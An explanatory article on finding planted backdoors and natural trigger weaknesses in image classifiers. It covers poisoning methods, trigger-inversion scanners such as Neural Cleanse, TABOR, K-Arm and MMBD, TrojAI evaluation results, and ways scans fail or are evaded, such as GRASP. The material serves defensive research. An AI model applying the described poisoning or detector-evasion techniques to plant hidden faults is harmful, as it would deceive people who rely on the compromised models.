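# Finding unknown triggers of failure in image models

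## What a hidden trigger is and why test images do not reveal it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "bucket". A classifier can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail when a picture contains one particular feature, called a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made such a classifier on purpose in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, to label any image containing a fork as a cicada. The trigger worked on only 30.8% of validation images.

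An engineer who receives this network will normally check its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images held back from training. Planting twelve faults together, including the fork, lowered accuracy on clean images (ordinary images without the trigger) by 2.9 percentage points. An engineer who never had the original network has no earlier figure to compare with the new one.

Forks hardly affect the score because they are rare. Casper and colleagues set a fork detector to pick out about 1 in 1,500 training images. At that rate, about 33 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would contain a fork, and with a 30.8% failure rate the model would mislabel about ten of them as cicadas. Ten errors in 50,000 lower the accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Fork is not an ImageNet class, so a table of accuracy by class would not group these errors together. If the trigger is something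 that ordinary photographs never contain, such as a particular sticker, the test set has no examples of it, so the trigger causes no errors there.

*BadNets* (2017), one of the founding studies, reported the same thing for traffic signs. Its triggers were about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign, and one version of the attack made a network classify a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign. On clean images the altered networks had about the same average accuracy as an untouched one, so they passed validation. Stephen Casper, lead author of the fork experiment, said in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that a test set can also reinforce a model's biases. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, a bad shortcut that works on one set also works on the other and raises the test score.

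### From pixels to a class score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called latent activations. When two images have similar activations, the network represents them similarly, even if they look different to a person. Someone looking for triggers can therefore use the activations as an embedding, a list of numbers for comparing images as the model represents them.

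The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a hypothetical three-class classifier, shown a photograph of a dinner table, assigns logits of 5 to "plate", 3 to "tray" and 1 to "cicada". The probabilities are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. If adding a fork to the photograph raises only the cicada logit, by 6, "cicada" rises to 87% and "plate" drops to 12%. A class's probability can also rise because the logits of other classes fall, so many searches use the target's logit, or the margin between it and the runner-up's, instead of the probability.

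The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number rises. For a small change δ to an image x,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + δ · ∇z(x)

so a change along the gradient raises the score faster than any other change of the same size. The approximation holds only close to x. A searcher therefore takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and steps again. Feature synthesis, the construction of an input feature by optimisation, mostly rests on this loop. Nothing in the loop makes the result look like a fork. Left alone it tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person, so each method adds a prior, a restriction to features that are small, smooth or realistic.

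The loop works well on images because a searcher can follow an image model's gradient all the way back to the pixels, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on planted faults. Language models break text into discrete tokens, which interrupts that path.

Several of the later methods use other models. An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Adjusting those numbers instead of the pixels keeps the results of a search looking like pictures. A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text description. Casper told Filan that the adversarial patches of about 2017 were very hard to interpret, that generators later produced more coherent ones, and that diffusion models improved on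 those.

CLIP has an image network and a text network, which place a picture and a matching caption close together in the same embedding space. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how CLIP can also classify pictures. The user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a fork" for each class, measures the cosine similarity between the picture and each phrase, divides each similarity by a learned constant and applies softmax.

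### Planted and natural triggers

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a deliberately planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. Attackers usually plant one through data poisoning, altering a small part of the training data so that the network learns the association during ordinary training. For the fork trigger, Casper and colleagues ran a pretrained detector over the training images and changed the label to "cicada" wherever it found a fork, leaving the pixels unchanged. They then trained the network for two more passes over the data.

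ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so roughly 850 labels were changed. That is a tiny share of the whole collection but a lot for one class, since the average class has only about 1,280 images. Anyone who could browse the training images labeled as cicadas would notice the forks, but someone with only the finished network can't see those images. Attackers can also avoid poisoning the training data by editing a network's weights directly or building the fault into its architecture, as Reese and colleagues describe.

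A natural-feature trigger is an object that occurs naturally in the scene, such as a fork. A patch trigger is a small picture that the attacker inserts. Casper and colleagues pasted a smiley emoji, 64 pixels wide, at random places in 1 of every 3,000 training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". They varied the emoji's colours, added noise and blurred its border, because otherwise the network might have learned to react to any sharp edge. A style trigger is a texture or style spread over the whole image. When they gave validation images the texture of elephant skin, the network classified all of them as ice cream. Success rates were 92% to 98% for patch triggers, 82% to 100% for style triggers and only 31% to 43% for natural-feature triggers.

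The examples so far are all universal triggers, which work on any image. A class-universal trigger works only on images of one true class, the source, and makes the network assign them to a wrong class chosen by the attacker, the target. For example, the same network classifies a wallet with a green star on it as an orangutan. To confine the effect to wallets, Casper and colleagues paired each starred wallet they relabelled with a starred image of something else that kept its correct label. Such a trigger is harder to find, because someone could test the star on many images of another class, such as geese, and see no effect. There are also more possibilities to check, since 1,000 classes give 999,000 possible pairs of source and target, compared with 1,000 possible targets for a universal trigger.

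Reese and colleagues tested even narrower conditions, such as triggers that work only in one part of the image or only in one colour. They also used colour filters over the whole picture, which are hard to detect with any method that looks for a compact patch.

A network can pick up a trigger-like weakness in ordinary training, without anyone planting it. This is called a natural failure. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds because its training pictures showed them together. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a VGG16, an older type of classifier, that had been trained normally on clean data. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the picture, made it assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. They found 315 such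 weaknesses across 56 models downloaded from the internet, 40 of them for images, and traced the weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. Existing scanners for planted trojans found at most 65.

That count depends on a broad definition. Tao and colleagues accept any fixed change to an input that fools the model without changing how a person judges the picture. The change need not be a feature that a person could name, so the definition includes patterns that resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to fool a model. Reese and colleagues faced the same ambiguity throughout their programme. When a patch strongly changed a network's output, it could be a trojan or an adversarial example, and the network's behaviour looked much the same in either case.

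### What the searcher has to work with

Full access to a network does not include a picture of its trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this point about access to the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. In practice, examples of a trigger come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or from analysis after an incident. Until one of these produces an example, the choice of method depends on four other things.

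| What the searcher may have | Methods open with it | Methods open without it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Gradient searches for a trigger; comparison of latent activations; statistics on the weights | Feeding in natural, pasted or generated images and recording the outputs |
| Clean images | Trying one candidate pattern on many images; separating a trigger from a class's ordinary features | Optimising an input from scratch to raise one class's score or margin |
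| A reference model believed to be free of the trojan | Comparing the suspect model with it | Comparing the suspect model's classes with one another |
| A known target class | Synthesising features, or searching natural images, for that class alone | Repeating the search for every class and looking for an outlier |

Access to the weights makes the largest difference, because nobody can compute exact gradients without them. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists reconstruction of triggers through queries alone, and a searcher who sees only outputs can also test combinations of photographs or of attributes described in words. The copy/paste search introduced by Casper and colleagues looks for natural images to paste into others. It needs the model's internals because it uses latent activations to choose its candidates.

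Clean images are usually easy to get, and detectors differ in which ones they need. Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, overlays one pattern on a set of clean images and adjusts the pattern until the model assigns as many of them as possible to the class being tested. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes a detector that needs a few clean images of every class to estimate that class's ordinary features. MMBD, an older detector in the paper's comparison, uses no clean images and optimises an input directly. The method from Jindal and colleagues uses about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the model's classes, plus the model's weights and a list of possible targets.

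Reference models matter most for weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters without running any images through it. Reese and colleagues found that this works best on smaller models and when reference models are available. Not knowing the target class mainly adds time. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that Neural Cleanse takes 14.6 seconds per class on a model with 1,286 classes, or 5.2 hours in all. Checking every class is tolerable when a scan takes seconds per class, but not when each class needs a slow search that ends with a person looking at pictures.

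### Why attribution maps need the trigger in the picture

Many engineers would first try an attribution map, which scores each pixel of one image for its part in the model's decision and is usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, sort attribution methods into two families. Gradient-based methods use the slopes of the output with respect to the pixels. Perturbation-based methods mask or alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) says attribution is still widely used to inspect what a model relies on, but warns that audits based on it can hide shortcuts that change position from image to image or appear in only some images.

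Both families of methods start with an existing image. A map of a goose photograph can show which pixels raised the goose score, but if a fork triggers the failure, the map cannot mark it unless the photograph contains one. Casper concludes in his 2024 thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, that tools that explain decisions on specific examples cannot help diagnose a bug without data that triggers it.

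Bacha and George show that an attribution map can mislead. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures, but only in the training set. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep for cows when it was missing. When they applied Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, to one of these errors, it mostly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the cause, because the square was not in the test image. They traced the error to the square by examining the training images that had most influenced the decision, which is impossible for someone who has only the model.

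Casper and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can locate a trigger when an engineer already has an image containing it. They planted the same patch trojans in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, inserted trigger patches into 100 images from outside the target class, and ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library, ten based on gradients and six on perturbation. They knew where each patch was, so they made a mask with 1 at every patch pixel and 0 everywhere else. They then computed the pixelwise Pearson correlation between the mask and each attribution map. A correlation of 1 means that the map rises and falls exactly with the mask, and 0 means no linear relation.

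The baseline was an edge detector, a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in an image. It does not use the network, so its output is the same for a trojaned model as for a sound one. If a map matches the patch no better than the edge detector's output does, there is little reason to think the map has located the trojan.

Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Plain gradient saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling did somewhat better than it on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls, so covering the smiley should make the bullfrog score collapse. The method is crude and dates from 2014, but it suits compact patches. The test included no style or natural-feature trojans, and Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known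 to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features that act together.

Casper and colleagues' scoring may have underrated the gradient methods. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods on trojaned networks by replacing the pixels that a map ranked highest with pixels from the clean original and checking whether the wrong output went away. Gradient-based methods, and methods that add up gradients along a path between a reference image and the real one, generally beat the Grad-CAM family. The comparison left out occlusion and similar methods as unreliable and computationally demanding, so it does not test occlusion's win. It found that gradient-based methods improve consistently when the user takes the absolute value of each pixel's score. Casper and colleagues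 correlated their masks with maps whose values could run from −1 to 1. If those maps kept their signs, strong negative scores on the patch would have counted against a method that had found it. An engineer who already has a triggered image could reasonably try occlusion first and gradients with absolute values second.

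## Checking every class for a small pattern that forces it

An engineer who has no image of the trigger can try to rebuild it from the trained network, an approach called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known form. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign network to read any sign with a white 4-by-4 square on it as a speed-limit sign. Changing 16 pixels is then enough to make the network label any picture a speed-limit sign. Forcing the label "yield sign" onto every picture normally takes a much larger change, because the attacker planted no trigger for it. The engineer therefore computes the smallest change that forces every picture into each class, and looks for a class where that change is unusually small.

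### The mask and the pattern

The search adjusts two grids of numbers. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there. For the pixel in row i and column j, and colour channel c, the stamped image x′ is

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c)

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between mix the two, so with a mask value of 0.25, an original brightness of 200 and a pattern brightness of 40 give 160. Attackers had so far used only masks of zeros and ones, but with values in between, the search can use gradients to improve the mask in small steps.

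For a suspected target class t and a set X of clean images, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, for x in X

Here f(x′) is the network's output for a stamped image. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to class t. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and close to zero when it is near 100%. The same mask and pattern have to work on every image in X, whereas an ordinary adversarial example only has to work on one.

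The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values. It counts the replaced pixels, with partly replaced ones counting as fractions. Without this term, the search could cover each image with a picture of the target class. The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working, and if it is too low, the mask grows larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the run so that the pattern moves more than 99% of the clean images into class t.

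The engineer repeats the search for every class and gets one mask size for each. To look for a trigger that works on only one source class, the engineer fills X with images of that class and runs a separate search for every pair of source and target classes.

### The outlier test

Some pattern will force almost any class, so finding one proves nothing. What matters is whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest. Take a network with ten classes and these mask sizes:

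| Mask size | 25 | 90 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 105 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | 74 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Score | 14.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The median size is 99, halfway between 98 and 100. The median of the ten sizes' distances from 99, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 5.2, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Each class's score is its distance divided by 5.2. The smallest mask scores 74 / 5.2, or about 14, which is above the threshold of 2.

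The largest mask also passes the threshold, with a score of 2.1. The test does not flag it, because a large mask means the class is unusually hard to force, and a planted shortcut makes a class easier to force. The test uses medians because a single extreme value barely changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the mask of 25 would score only about 2.9, because it would shift the mean towards itself and inflate the standard deviation.

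Wang and colleagues tried the test on six trojaned networks for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces, and on a clean counterpart of each. The smallest mask scored above 3 in every trojaned network and below 2 in every clean one. The test was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Wang and colleagues regard the 23 as classes that are easier to force. Chance could also account for that many, because if mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 classes, would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. But the clean version of the same network produced no flags.

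### Better penalties, faster searches and a test without images

Later in 2019, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, reported that Neural Cleanse often failed when they varied the size, shape and position of the trigger. They looked at the wrong patterns it produced and added a penalty for each kind of mistake:

- Some patterns were far too large, so one penalty grows with the size of the mask and with any colour left outside it.
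- Some were scattered across the image. A second penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact shapes.
- Some worked by covering the object itself. The third penalty therefore requires the network to recognise the image correctly when the masked area is blanked out.
- Some contained the true trigger plus a lot of useless surroundings. The fourth penalty requires the pattern to produce the target class on its own, without the rest of the image.

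TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, compactness and three success rates. These rates measure how often the pattern forces the target class, how often the network is right once the pattern is cropped out, and how often the most important features alone still produce the target class.

These penalties are priors suited to a particular attacker. Guo and colleagues assume that the trigger is a geometric shape or common symbol in a corner of the image. The gain can be large under that assumption. For a black 60-by-60 square in the top left corner of ImageNet pictures, Neural Cleanse recovered 4% of the trigger's area and TABOR recovered 93%. For a 100-by-100 Firefox logo, though, TABOR recovered only 9%. Almost all of the area it marked lay on the logo, so the result located the trigger without showing what it was.

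Full scans can also be slow. Wang and colleagues estimated that scanning their most complex face networks, which had 2,622 classes, could take up to 17 days. They shortened scans by stopping each search after about ten steps and finishing only the 100 most promising classes, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. This cut the scan of the 1,283-face network from 5.2 hours to 1.3. But the true target can look unpromising at first. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a 14-class network in which the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so an early cut discarded it.

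Their own method, K-Arm, never discards a class on the strength of its early masks. Its name comes from a classic problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", and must keep deciding which to play next. Here each arm is a possible target class, or a pair of source and target. After two rounds of optimisation on every arm, K-Arm picks one arm at a time. It picks at random with a probability of 30%, and otherwise takes the arm with the highest value of

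(S₁ − S) / T + β / S

where S₁ is the size of the first mask that worked for that arm, S is the current size, T is the time spent on it so far and β is 100,000. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, but its text makes clear that shrinking should raise the value.) Suppose one class's mask has gone from 5,200 to 5,000 in 100 seconds, and another's from 20,000 to 12,000 in the same time. The first scores 2 + 20 = 22 and the second 80 + 8 = 88. The second gets the next round even though its mask is more than twice as large, because it is still shrinking quickly.

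K-Arm can also rule out many arms before it starts scanning. Poisoned training images still contain features of their true classes, so a trojaned network tends to give the target class a fairly high logit even on clean images. For universal triggers, K-Arm keeps only classes whose logit is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet, this left about 20 of the 1,000 classes. Shen and colleagues scanned seven ImageNet networks with universal trojans and seven clean ones. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per network and classified 71% of them correctly, while K-Arm took under four minutes per network and classified all 14 correctly. Reese and colleagues reported that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner, ABS.

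TopoTrigger, which Reese and colleagues also describe, adds two terms to the search. The first favours masks with few separate pieces, using persistent homology, a technique that tracks how regions of the mask appear and merge as a cut-off value moves. The second favours candidates that differ from those already found, so that several runs produce a varied set of patterns. A small neural network is then used to predict whether the model is trojaned from the shape, colour and effect of the candidates. This network must be trained on other models whose status is known. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of those models, so it is much less useful to someone who has only one network to check.

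All these methods need clean images and an assumption about what the trigger looks like. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, do without both. For each class t, their detector, also written MMBD, starts from several random images and changes the whole image to maximise the margin

z_t(x) − max z_k(x), over all classes k other than t

which is the logit of class t minus the highest logit of any other class. It keeps the largest margin found for each class and tests whether one is unusually large. The idea is that planting a trojan lets the target class beat its rivals by more than an ordinary class can, whether the trigger was a patch, a faint overlay or something else. One search per class is enough even if the trigger works on a single source class.

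However, MMBD does not reconstruct a trigger, so an engineer can use it to learn that "cicada" is suspicious, but not that forks are the cause. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also limit their claim to attacks with a sufficiently high success rate. A weak trigger like the fork may not produce a large enough margin for MMBD to detect.

### How the methods did in the TrojAI tests

Developers usually test a detector on networks they trojaned themselves. In TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began testing in 2020, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead built the networks, about half of them trojaned, and contracted research teams wrote the detectors. In the first four image rounds, the networks classified synthetic pictures of sign-like shapes on street backgrounds. The triggers were coloured polygons or, in some networks, colour filters over the whole image.

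For each round, NIST published a training set of networks with their status marked and kept a test set hidden. Teams submitted their detectors in software containers, and NIST ran each one on a machine with no network connection and returned the results. Reese and colleagues explain that this kept people from studying the hidden models by hand. Teams could still improve their scores by trial and error because they could submit about twice a day. NIST held back another set of networks to check for this. In the second to fourth rounds, Shen and colleagues had an average of ten minutes per network.

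A detector had to return a probability that each network was trojaned, and NIST scored these probabilities in two ways. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cross-entropy, which was also used in the search for a mask, is here minus the logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over the networks. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69. A detector that gives 99% to the wrong answer scores 4.6 for that network, so a few confident mistakes can make the average much worse. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. NIST first ranked entries by cross-entropy and later switched to AUC, because it wanted to know whether a detector could tell the networks apart, regardless of how well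 its probabilities were calibrated.

Reese and colleagues list these trigger-inversion results for image classifiers, with AUC first and cross-entropy second:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
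| September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

The list names teams rather than methods, but Purdue's team developed K-Arm and SRI's worked on TopoTrigger. The two measures can disagree, as Indiana's result for August 2020 shows. Its detector ranked the networks better than chance, but its cross-entropy was about nine times what it would have been if it had always answered 50%.

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion produced acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds across all kinds of AI model. They list 17, including text, object-detection and reinforcement-learning rounds. They give no numerical threshold for "acceptable", and a round could qualify on either measure.

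An AUC of 0.9 means that when a detector scores a clean network and a trojaned one, the clean one gets the more suspicious score one time in ten. An engineer with a single unfamiliar network should probably expect worse, because in most of the image rounds the teams could tune their detectors on about 1,000 labelled networks made in the same way as the hidden ones. NIST also trained its networks to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, which leaves fewer accidental patterns that a scan could wrongly flag as triggers. But the engineer can spend longer than ten minutes on a real audit.

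Shen and colleagues compared scanners on the public training networks of the first four rounds, leaving out networks with filter triggers, which some of the scanners could not handle. In the first round, TABOR judged 80% of the networks correctly and Neural Cleanse 72%. The next three rounds had more classes and included triggers tied to one source class. In those rounds, TABOR's accuracy fell to between 55% and 60%, and it took over eight hours per network. The best version of K-Arm judged 89% to 91% correctly, in under six minutes per network. Much of its lead came from searching each pair of classes in both directions. This helps distinguish a planted trigger, which usually works in only one direction, from a natural similarity that makes two classes easy to turn into each other.

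### How the scan goes wrong

For ImageNet, checking every target class and every pair of source and target takes a million searches. Neural Cleanse is too slow for such a scan, which Shen and colleagues estimated would take two weeks for one network. Faster methods leave most of the searches unfinished, so they may stop the search that would have found the trigger. Even with K-Arm's scheduling, the true target never ranked first in about 10% of a sample of trojaned TrojAI networks.

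An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions. Each square made the network predict the same traffic sign. A single scan found only one square, but that was enough to flag the class. They then retrained the network to ignore that pattern and scanned again, and after three such cycles every square worked less than 5% of the time. Repeated scans can still miss a trigger. After Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for one class and removed the first, TABOR found the second in a traffic-sign network but missed it in an ImageNet network.

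The outlier test also fails when many classes have triggers, because small masks are no longer unusual. Suppose five of the ten classes in the worked example had planted triggers, with mask sizes of 25, 27, 28, 30 and 31, and the others had mask sizes of 100, 100, 102, 105 and 110. The median would be 65.5 and the scaled deviation about 55, so the mask of 25 would score only 0.7. In practice the test can fail when a smaller share of classes have triggers. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had them. The reconstructed patterns were still correct, so a person who looked through all of them could have spotted the problem.

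Large triggers remove the difference in mask size that the test depends on. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, its mask was no longer smaller than those of ordinary classes. The limit varies with the network. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces, where ordinary classes need larger masks. A style trigger, such as the elephant-skin texture, may have no small mask to find. More generally, Reese and colleagues state that inversion assumes a trigger is consistent and small. They also describe GRASP, an attack that changes how the network responds to images close to a triggered one, so that gradient-based searches miss the trigger.

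Finally, a scan can flag the right class and still give the engineer a useless picture of the trigger, because the search finds any small pattern that works, whether or not it looks like the attacker's. For the simple white squares, Wang and colleagues recovered patterns in the right place and of roughly the right shape. But in two face networks trojaned by a method that designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons, the recovered patterns were in the wrong place, looked different and were far smaller, with a size of 311 against 3,481 for the original square in one case. The recovered patterns and the original triggers also worked through largely different neurons. When Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern, its success rate fell to 10%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87% of the time.

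A small pattern that doesn't look like anything recognisable may be a distorted version of a real trojan's trigger. It may also come from features the network learned for the class in ordinary training, a problem that Ex-Ray, FeatureRE and class subspace orthogonalisation address.

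## Separating a planted trigger from a class's ordinary features

A patch can push images into a class just by looking like that class. Liu, Shen and colleagues (*EX-RAY*, 2021) downloaded an ordinary ImageNet network and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it classify 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, which are small songbirds. The patch showed a junco's eye and beak. Nobody had planted this weakness, but a scan for unusually small patterns can wrongly flag it as a trojan.

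False alarms are common when classes resemble one another. One clean TrojAI network had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed in the small symbol at the centre. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported a trojan, because a patch resembling one sign's symbol made the network classify the other sign as that one. Liu and colleagues found weaknesses like this in up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in TrojAI's second round. Searching for larger triggers makes the problem worse. When they let ABS build triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged over 400 of the 552 networks.

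Strong ordinary features can also hide a trojan. MMBD flags a class whose largest possible margin over the other classes is unusually high. A very distinctive clean class may have a margin as high as the target class's, in which case the target class no longer stands out.

### Taking the class's own features out of the search

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called class subspace orthogonalisation. The target class gets its high score from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while every other class has only its ordinary features. If a search cannot use a class's ordinary features, only the target class should still reach a high score.

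The argument is clearest for a linear classifier, which has one weight vector per class, multiplies the input by each, and picks the class with the highest result. Under some common training methods, a class's weight vector is a sum of its training examples, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Poisoning adds triggered examples to the target class's sum. Because these examples come from other classes, they normally add a component that no combination of the target class's clean examples can produce.

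Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and b is the trigger. The target class has the weight vector 3a + 2b, and another class has 5c. The highest score that an input of length 1 can reach for a class is the length of that class's weight vector, which is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, for the target and 5 for the other class. A detector that picks the class with the highest possible score therefore misses the trojan. If the input must also be perpendicular to the class's own clean features (a for the target and c for the other class), the highest scores become 2 and 0, and the detector picks the target.

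In a deep network, the engineer first has to find out which activations carry a class's ordinary features. Let h(x) be the latent activations of image x at the last convolutional layer. The method learns a mask v, with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation, from a few clean images of class t by minimising

ℓ(v ⊙ h(x)) − ℓ((1 − v) ⊙ h(x)), summed over the clean images

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ℓ is the cross-entropy for class t when the rest of the network receives only those activations. The first term is low when the network can recognise the class from the activations the mask keeps, and the second is low when it can't recognise the class from the activations the mask removes.

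The penalty for a candidate image x is then

C_t(x) = average of max(0, cos(h(x), v ⊙ h(u))), over clean images u of class t

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. MMBD with the penalty maximises its usual margin minus λ · C_t(x). Yang and colleagues set λ to 400, to keep the penalty roughly in balance with the margin. Replacing negative similarities with 0 matters, because otherwise the search could gain by moving towards the opposite of the class's features. Without this step, detection of a small patch trigger fell from 96% to 70%.

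They tested the method on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and 40 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each attack they trained ten trojaned networks and scanned each one five times. A scan counted as correct only if it also named the right target class. The table gives MMBD's percentage of correct scans, without and then with the penalty, averaged over attack types.

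| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean networks | 86 → 96 | 76 → 86 | 78 → 88 |
| Universal triggers | 72 → 85 | 64 → 83 | 69 → 82 |
| Triggers for chosen source classes | 55 → 90 | 53 → 92 | 56 → 89 |
| Harder attack on chosen source classes | 18 → 77 | 39 → 66 | 34 → 61 |

The last two rows cover the same four kinds of trigger. In the harder attack, the trigger works only on images from the chosen source classes, like the green star that works only on wallets. The penalty raises detection of this attack by 27 to 59 percentage points, but about a quarter to two fifths of the trojans still go undetected.

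Neural Cleanse gained less. Its average for universal triggers rose from 55% to 69% on CIFAR-10, from 64% to 73% on GTSRB and from 58% to 64% on TinyImageNet. The smaller gain matters to an engineer who wants to see the trigger, because MMBD does not reconstruct one.

The method worked almost as well with five clean images per class as with ten. When 30% of the clean images had wrong labels, detection of the patch trigger fell only from 96% to 90%. Yang and colleagues poisoned as few training images as they could while keeping the triggers effective, which made the trojans hard to detect. But even the least reliable attack in the table worked on about 81% of images on average. The fork trigger is far less reliable, and its network has 1,000 classes, so these results are weak evidence of whether the penalty would expose it.

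The penalty should fail when the trigger shares the target class's features. To test this, Yang and colleagues planted pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". MMBD with the penalty still detected 90% of these trojans when the pieces were most visible, perhaps because their activations still differed somewhat from those of real dogs. It detected only 40% of trojans from an attack that trains the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly, though MMBD alone detected none of them.

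### Ex-Ray: exchanging activations between two classes

Ex-Ray, a method from Liu and colleagues, checks candidate triggers found by another scanner. If a candidate makes the model classify images of class V as class T, Ex-Ray tests whether it does so through the same neurons that ordinarily separate V from T.

To find those neurons, the method looks for the smallest set that can switch the output in both directions. Copying their activations from a T image into the processing of a V image must change the output to T, and copying them from a V image into the processing of a T image must change it to V. The result is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, where intermediate values mix the two activations. Ex-Ray then computes a second mask in the same way, between plain V images and V images with the candidate trigger.

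A candidate consists of ordinary features if its mask largely overlaps the mask between the classes. Ex-Ray measures the overlap by adding up the smaller value at each position and dividing by the smaller of the two masks' totals. Suppose the mask between the classes is (1, 0.5, 0, 1) and the candidate's mask is (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9). The smaller values add up to 2.2 and the smaller total is 2.4, so the overlap is 92%. A candidate with the mask (0, 0.4, 1, 0.1) would overlap by only 33% and look planted. Ex-Ray also classes a candidate as natural if the two masks can replace each other and still change the output for over 80% of the images.

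The exchange has to work both ways because a patch can turn V into T by covering up V's features without adding any of T's, and copying in one direction misses the covered features. In one clean network, the one-way masks shared only one neuron even though the candidate was plainly the target's own symbol.

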